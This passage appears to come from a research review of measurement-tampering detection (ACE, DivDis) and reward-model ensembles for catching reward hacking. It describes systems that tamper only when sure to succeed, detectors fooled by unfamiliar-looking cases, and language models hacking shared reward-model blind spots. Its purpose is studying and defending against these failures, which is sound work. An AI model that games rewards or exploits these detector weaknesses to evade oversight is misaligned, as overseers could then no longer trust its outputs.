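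The theory predicts ACE's lead over DivDis. The diamond is safe in about 40% of the untrusted vault programs, and all the measurements are positive in 50% of them. If these two features were independent, as DivDis assumes, they would disagree on 50% of the programs (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5), but they disagree on about 10%.

ACE used a lower bound of 0.1 on the mix rate, which was almost exactly the true rate. An overseer would not normally know how often a system tampers, and ACE's accuracy on images was lower when the bound was far from the true rate.

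The scores also vary between studies. Roger and colleagues reported 0.95 and 0.86 for the same probe. When Daniels and colleagues repeated the experiment, the probe scored 0.10 higher on the stories, which they suspect was due to small differences in how the underlying model was trained. Comparisons between methods are therefore only meaningful within one study.

### What the outcome head may have learned

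The outcome head could achieve a high AUC without learning whether the diamond is safe. The untrusted programs are more complicated than the trusted ones, so the head could satisfy ACE's loss by predicting "bad" for the programs that look least familiar. This would work well if fake positives look stranger than real ones, and there is evidence that they do. Roger and colleagues trained another probe only to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted positives, and it beat the simple baselines on both the vault programs and the stories.

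A detector that flags unfamiliar behaviour would fail once honest behaviour also became unfamiliar. This might happen when a more capable system finds legitimate but surprising solutions.

The vault test also cannot distinguish a head that detects the diamond from one that detects tampering, because its test set leaves out programs where the diamond is safe but at least one measurement would have been positive without the diamond. Roger and colleagues left these programs out deliberately, because an overseer could use either kind of detector.

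ACE's main potential advantage is that it does not need examples of failed tampering. A sophisticated system might tamper only when it is sure to succeed, which would leave the evidence probe with nothing to learn from. The benchmark's other two datasets would test this better because they lack strong evidence of failed tampering, but Daniels and colleagues did not use them. In one of them, the task is to judge whether a program is correct given its test results, and none of Roger and colleagues' methods clearly beat the simple baselines on it.

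Both models are very small by current standards, and no AI system did any tampering in these experiments. People wrote the templates for the vault programs, and GPT-4 wrote the stories. The results show that disagreement can separate an outcome from its measurements in artificial examples, but not that it would catch a system that had learned during training to tamper.

### Reward models with several heads

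Developers use reward models to train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns a score r for each answer such that

probability that people prefer A to B = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. The language model then trains to produce answers with high scores. As it changes, its answers become less like the ones people compared, and it may find answers that score well but are not good. This is called reward hacking.

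Disagreement among several reward models could be a warning sign for such answers. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan describe a way to build several with little extra training time in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (first posted in 2024, since revised). They trained Gemma-2B-IT with a single reward head on about 50,000 preference pairs, then froze the backbone, added nine more heads and trained all ten on the same data. The second stage took 7 hours, compared with 51 for the first, and updated only 20,480 parameters.

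The training loss is the sum of the ten heads' individual losses, with no diversity term, so each head trains independently. The heads differ because they start from different weights and training stops after half a pass through the data. Longer training on the same frozen features would probably make them more alike.

Banerjee and colleagues measured how much the heads' scores varied on four sets of questions. The scores run from 1 to 20, and the table gives the average variance across the ten heads.

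| Questions | Variance of the preferred answer's score | Variance of the gap between the two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

The first column overstates how much the heads differ because it includes constant offsets between them. A variance of 4 means that scores typically differ from their mean by about 2 points, but a head that scores every answer 2 points higher than another still prefers the same answers. The second column removes these offsets, and almost no disagreement remains on reasoning questions.

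Even so, the variation can be useful. Banerjee and colleagues built a second set of 20 heads on a different backbone, this time training the backbone as well. They centred one head's score, divided it by the variance of the other heads' scores, and used the result as the reward. An answer 2 points above average counts for 2 if the variance is 1, but 0.5 if the variance is 4. The table shows how often training left a language model worse than it started. The two limits are the smallest and largest amounts by which training could change the model.

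| Reward | Pythia-1.4B: tight limit | Loose limit | Qwen2.5-7B: tight limit | Loose limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head's score | 15.5% | 37.8% | 27.7% | 64.3% |
| Score minus 0.1 × variance | 15.7% | 37.2% | 26.7% | 62.3% |
| Score divided by variance | 14.8% | 24.7% | 7.0% | 4.7% |

Dividing by the variance helped a great deal with the larger model, even though the heads had not been trained to disagree. But the results were scored as better or worse using another reward model, which came from the same project as the heads' preference data and may share some of the heads' errors. In a separate simulation, variance estimates from only three members were so noisy that using them was worse than ignoring uncertainty.

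### Errors that every member shares

A warning based on variance fails if all the members make the same mistake. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how often this happens. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then made five reward models from each copy, using different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

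All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary preference data, with standard deviations of around one percentage point or less. They differed much more when choosing the best of 16 new answers. Two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different answers more than half the time. Reward models from the same pretraining run were more likely to overestimate the same answers, and using larger models did not remove this effect.

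Ensembles of five reward models helped, especially when each member came from a different pretraining run. In one test, a language model wrote several summaries of a Reddit post, and either a single reward model or an ensemble picked one. A larger reward model then compared that summary with one from the original language model. It scored the picked summary higher 85.3% of the time for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining. Heads on one frozen backbone share even more than the members of either ensemble, so they are probably more prone to shared errors.

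Even separate pretraining did not prevent reward hacking. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models on the ensembles' scores, they found several bad habits that every member rewarded:

- A model trained to be helpful wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data.
- A model trained to write good summaries doubled their length and copied more of the original text.
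- A model trained to write factually accurate summaries made them shorter and left out numbers.

The lists were about equally common among the preferred and rejected answers in the preference data, so the members had all come to reward a feature that the labels barely favoured, if at all. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to be uncertain near the boundary between good and bad answers but overconfident far from their training data. Training can push the language model into regions where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) likewise warns that ensembles cannot eliminate reward hacking without more information about unfamiliar answers.

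### Adding a diversity loss to reward models

Little published work trains reward models with an explicit diversity loss. The clearest example is *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024), in which each ensemble member is a set of small matrices (LoRA adapters) added to a shared language model. Giving the adapters different random starting weights did not produce good uncertainty estimates, which the paper attributes to a lack of diversity. The paper therefore adds a loss term that increases the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the ensemble's weight matrix.

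The nuclear norm of the matrix that stacks the members' weight vectors is larger when the vectors point in different directions. For two vectors of length 1, it is about 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are at right angles. A second term limits the overall size of the weights, so that training cannot raise the norm just by making them larger.

Adapters may be a better starting point than heads because they can change the features themselves. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads. However, different weights do not guarantee different features, as Yunis found with image networks.

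Other methods produce varied reward models without a diversity loss. HyRe, for example, gets its variety from fixed random networks. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train reward models in sequence so that their votes match how people's opinions divide. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B and the first model scores A higher, the ensemble puts A's support at 100%, which is 40 percentage points too high. The second model trains on this error, which pushes it towards B. On four datasets, two to four reward models were enough to match the division of opinion better than any single model that always picks one answer.

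This makes the reward models disagree where people disagree. It does not help when all the annotators favour a misleading feature, because the next model then has no remaining error to correct. Neither this method nor the nuclear-norm loss trains reward models to disagree on new, unlabelled answers from the language model they are judging, which is where Eisenstein and colleagues found the shared errors.
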